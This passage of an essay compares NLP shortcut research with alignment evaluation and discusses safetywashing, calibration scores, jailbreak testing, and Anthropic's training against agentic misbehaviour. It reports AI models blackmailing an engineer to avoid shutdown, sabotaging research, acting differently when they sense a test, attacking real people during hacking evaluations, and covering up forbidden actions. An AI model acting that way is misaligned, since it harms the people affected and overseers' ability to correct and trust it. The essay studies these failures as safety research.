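The advice needs some caution. Rankings show only the order of scores, so two can agree perfectly even if every model fails most of the test. An overall score can also hide a particular weakness. For example, models that did well on intact MNLI items still relied on annotators' cues when the nouns were removed. The companies with the most computing power may also put the most work into safety, in which case the effects of that work would be mistaken for effects of scale.

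A low or negative correlation is evidence that scale has not been fixing the problem, but much weaker evidence that research will fix it. The test may be noisy or badly designed, and Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good. On MACHIAVELLI, which measures power-seeking in text adventure games, the models' scores hardly differed, so there was little basis for ranking them. A problem can also be important, unaffected by scale, and too hard for anyone to solve.

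Research did help against jailbreaks. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, describes the state institute's tests of advanced models. Its testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. One model generation later, they needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long. They could still get past every system's protections. But protection varied between companies, which suggests that each company's work against jailbreaks mattered, not just its model's capability.

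The choice of score can decide whether a problem looks like one that scale will fix. Calibration is an example. A well-calibrated model that is 70% sure of its answers gets 70% of them right. One common measure, the Brier score, can be split into two parts, where c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

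Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is always 70% sure and right 70% of the time scores 0 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. One that is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time scores 0.0475. Lower is better, so the second model appears better calibrated, though both are perfectly calibrated. Across chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, while a measure based on the first part alone had a correlation of 20.1%. A company that reported Brier scores could therefore announce progress on calibration when it had only trained a more accurate model. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and judged around half of the tests they examined to be open to it.

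### Training on the test, again

A company can also mislead itself by training on cases that resemble its test. Jia and Liang's retrained network handled misleading sentences only in the places where such sentences had appeared during training, and Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude.

In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional situations where an AI agent could reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down, and some models did. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train Claude not to behave this way. Most of the experiments were on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

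The researchers first tried the obvious fix, training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused the unethical option. Claude generated the scenarios to resemble the test. The training reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. When the training answers also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

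Training on test-like scenarios would look successful to anyone who had only those tests, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations. Anthropic also has evidence from a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Sonnet 4.5 also started to misbehave in tests when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested.

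The better repair looked much less like the test. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice, with nothing to lose itself. About 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the test scores as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios that imitated the test, and the resulting model did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour.

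One of the experiments suggests that the content of the answers mattered a great deal, not just how much the conversations differed from the test. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and character Claude should have. Without that step, the conversations were just as unlike the test, but the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

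Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Ordinary safety exercises even worked a little better when they included descriptions of tools that Claude had no use for, probably because this made the exercises more varied. NLP researchers had found something similar when they varied the position of distracting sentences.

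This work also documents a diagnosis that changed how a company trained its models, which is evidence mostly missing for NLP. The researchers considered whether Claude's training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, but concluded that the main problem was that nearly all the safety training had consisted of chats without tools. When given tools and a dramatic situation, Claude seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories. It behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation. Anthropic used the new training methods in every production model from Opus 4.5 onward. The diagnosis came from varying the inputs and the training data, so it is a success for behavioural diagnosis and not for the study of model internals.

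It is still unclear how far the repair generalizes. A reader of *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a forum post about the research, objected that nobody knows whether the model absorbed the values or a proxy that correlates with them in training. This is the shortcut problem again, and an audit can't rule it out if the proxy works throughout the audit. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts come from Anthropic, so differences between companies' methods are unlikely to explain why they differ. The gains from advice and stories are probably real but not yet typical.

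Training against tests can also work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving a model's general ability. The study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several benchmarks may have helped, since a trick that raises the score on one is less likely to raise the scores on all of them. Testing on larger models was a fairer trial than most NLP repairs got, though it does not show whether the methods would work on a new generation of models.

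### Where the comparison breaks down

NLP researchers could usually say what the right answer was. People disagree about some NLI items, but no one argued that a network should accept the false inferences in HANS. Ethical dilemmas have no agreed answers, which caused trouble for Kutasov and colleagues when they filtered training transcripts with the model that scored Claude's answers during training. This worked worse than filtering with a language model that only checked whether the assistant had refused, and the researchers believe the scoring model did not capture proper behaviour well in these situations. Much of their later success depended on rewriting answers to fit a written constitution, and a company with different values could call the same change in behaviour a failure.

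A second difference is that BERT could not recognise that it was being tested. It failed HANS in the same way whether or not it was being observed, so researchers could treat its answers as its normal behaviour. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the results were misleading, because a model can consider this and still behave as it would elsewhere. But it weakens the usual way of checking a repair. NLP researchers who doubted a gain on one test could try a different one. If a model behaves well because it recognises tests, a second test may mislead researchers in the same way.

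Training can make this worse. The advice data might teach Claude better values, or it might make Claude quicker to notice that a scenario looks like an ethics exam. Either would lower the blackmail rate. As a precaution, Kutasov and colleagues used models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios. Those models could not have read about the test, but they might still have recognised that they were being tested.

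Errors can also do more harm now. When a network mislabelled a sentence about a judge and a baker, no one was harmed, and researchers could spend years comparing repairs. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test of AI agents' hacking skills in which the agents had internet access. In a small number of runs, they took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests until it had restricted internet access and begun to monitor the agents as they worked. When testing a model can itself cause harm, waiting for the next generation to remove a fault is much riskier, even if the correlations suggest that it will.

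The faults in NLP models mostly shrank as the models improved, which is also encouraging but may not carry over to alignment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about later ones. If he is right, today's models don't have the faults that matter most, so researchers can't yet build a test like HANS for them.

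### Should researchers still bet on understanding?

These differences provide the best reasons to invest in interpretability despite its modest record in NLP. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that nobody can stop the technology's progress, but people can influence the order in which things are built. He wants interpretability to mature before models become much more powerful. Training could produce a model that deceives people or seeks power without anyone intending it, and such tendencies are hard to detect. He wrote that there was no solid real-world evidence of them because nobody could catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts.

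The argument for looking inside models doesn't depend on whether probing for grammar ever improved one. Every shortcut in NLP eventually produced a wrong answer that a good enough test could find. A model that hides its aims might produce only right answers until it matters, so looking inside might be the only way to discover those aims. The argument's weakness is that evidence of hidden aims would also be missing if there were none.

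Since then, researchers have had real incidents to study. Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators in such cases often need to know what the model was "thinking", but Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In NLP, scale improved the alternatives to studying a model closely, but in alignment it seems to be making one of the main alternatives, monitoring written reasoning, harder.

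Understanding may also turn out to be easier than the field has assumed. Researchers built sparse autoencoders because they believed that networks short of neurons pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), now thinks they misread much of this evidence. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, he and others had found almost no neurons they could interpret. With ordinary improvements to the network's design, but the same size and training data, he finds that 99% to 100% are easy to interpret. If that holds for language models, the autoencoders' poor results are weak evidence about the limits of understanding, because researchers were trying to separate concepts that weren't mixed together. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company,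 and calls the essay a working hypothesis. Repairing a model would also take more than being able to interpret its neurons.

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Safetywashing*, took the opposite side with Laura Hiscott in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that a large network is too complex to explain by building up from its smallest parts, and that researchers should start from its overall behaviour and the broad patterns in its activations. Their objection is mainly to one way of understanding models, rather than to understanding them at all. It is also compatible with the probes on Gemini and Claude, which detect broad patterns without explaining the parts.

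*Safetywashing* left out research on transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks. Without benchmarks, a field is harder to accuse of safetywashing, but its supporters also can't show that it achieves something scale would not. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* responded to much the same difficulty by choosing problems on which progress could be measured. *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the more ambitious programme occupies the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers, a sizeable number for a small field.

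The repairs to Claude's blackmail problem are a strong example of what those researchers could do instead. They came from watching what the model did and rewriting its training data. Even that work may soon need fewer people. In the study by Chen and colleagues, AI agents and 28 experienced researchers tried to improve results on the same benchmarks. The researchers had up to eight hours each, and the best of the agents' methods beat theirs. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start didn't help. But the agents had a benchmark for each failure before they began, so they could not have started on a failure that nobody had noticed, or on one that appears only when a model detects no sign that it is being tested.
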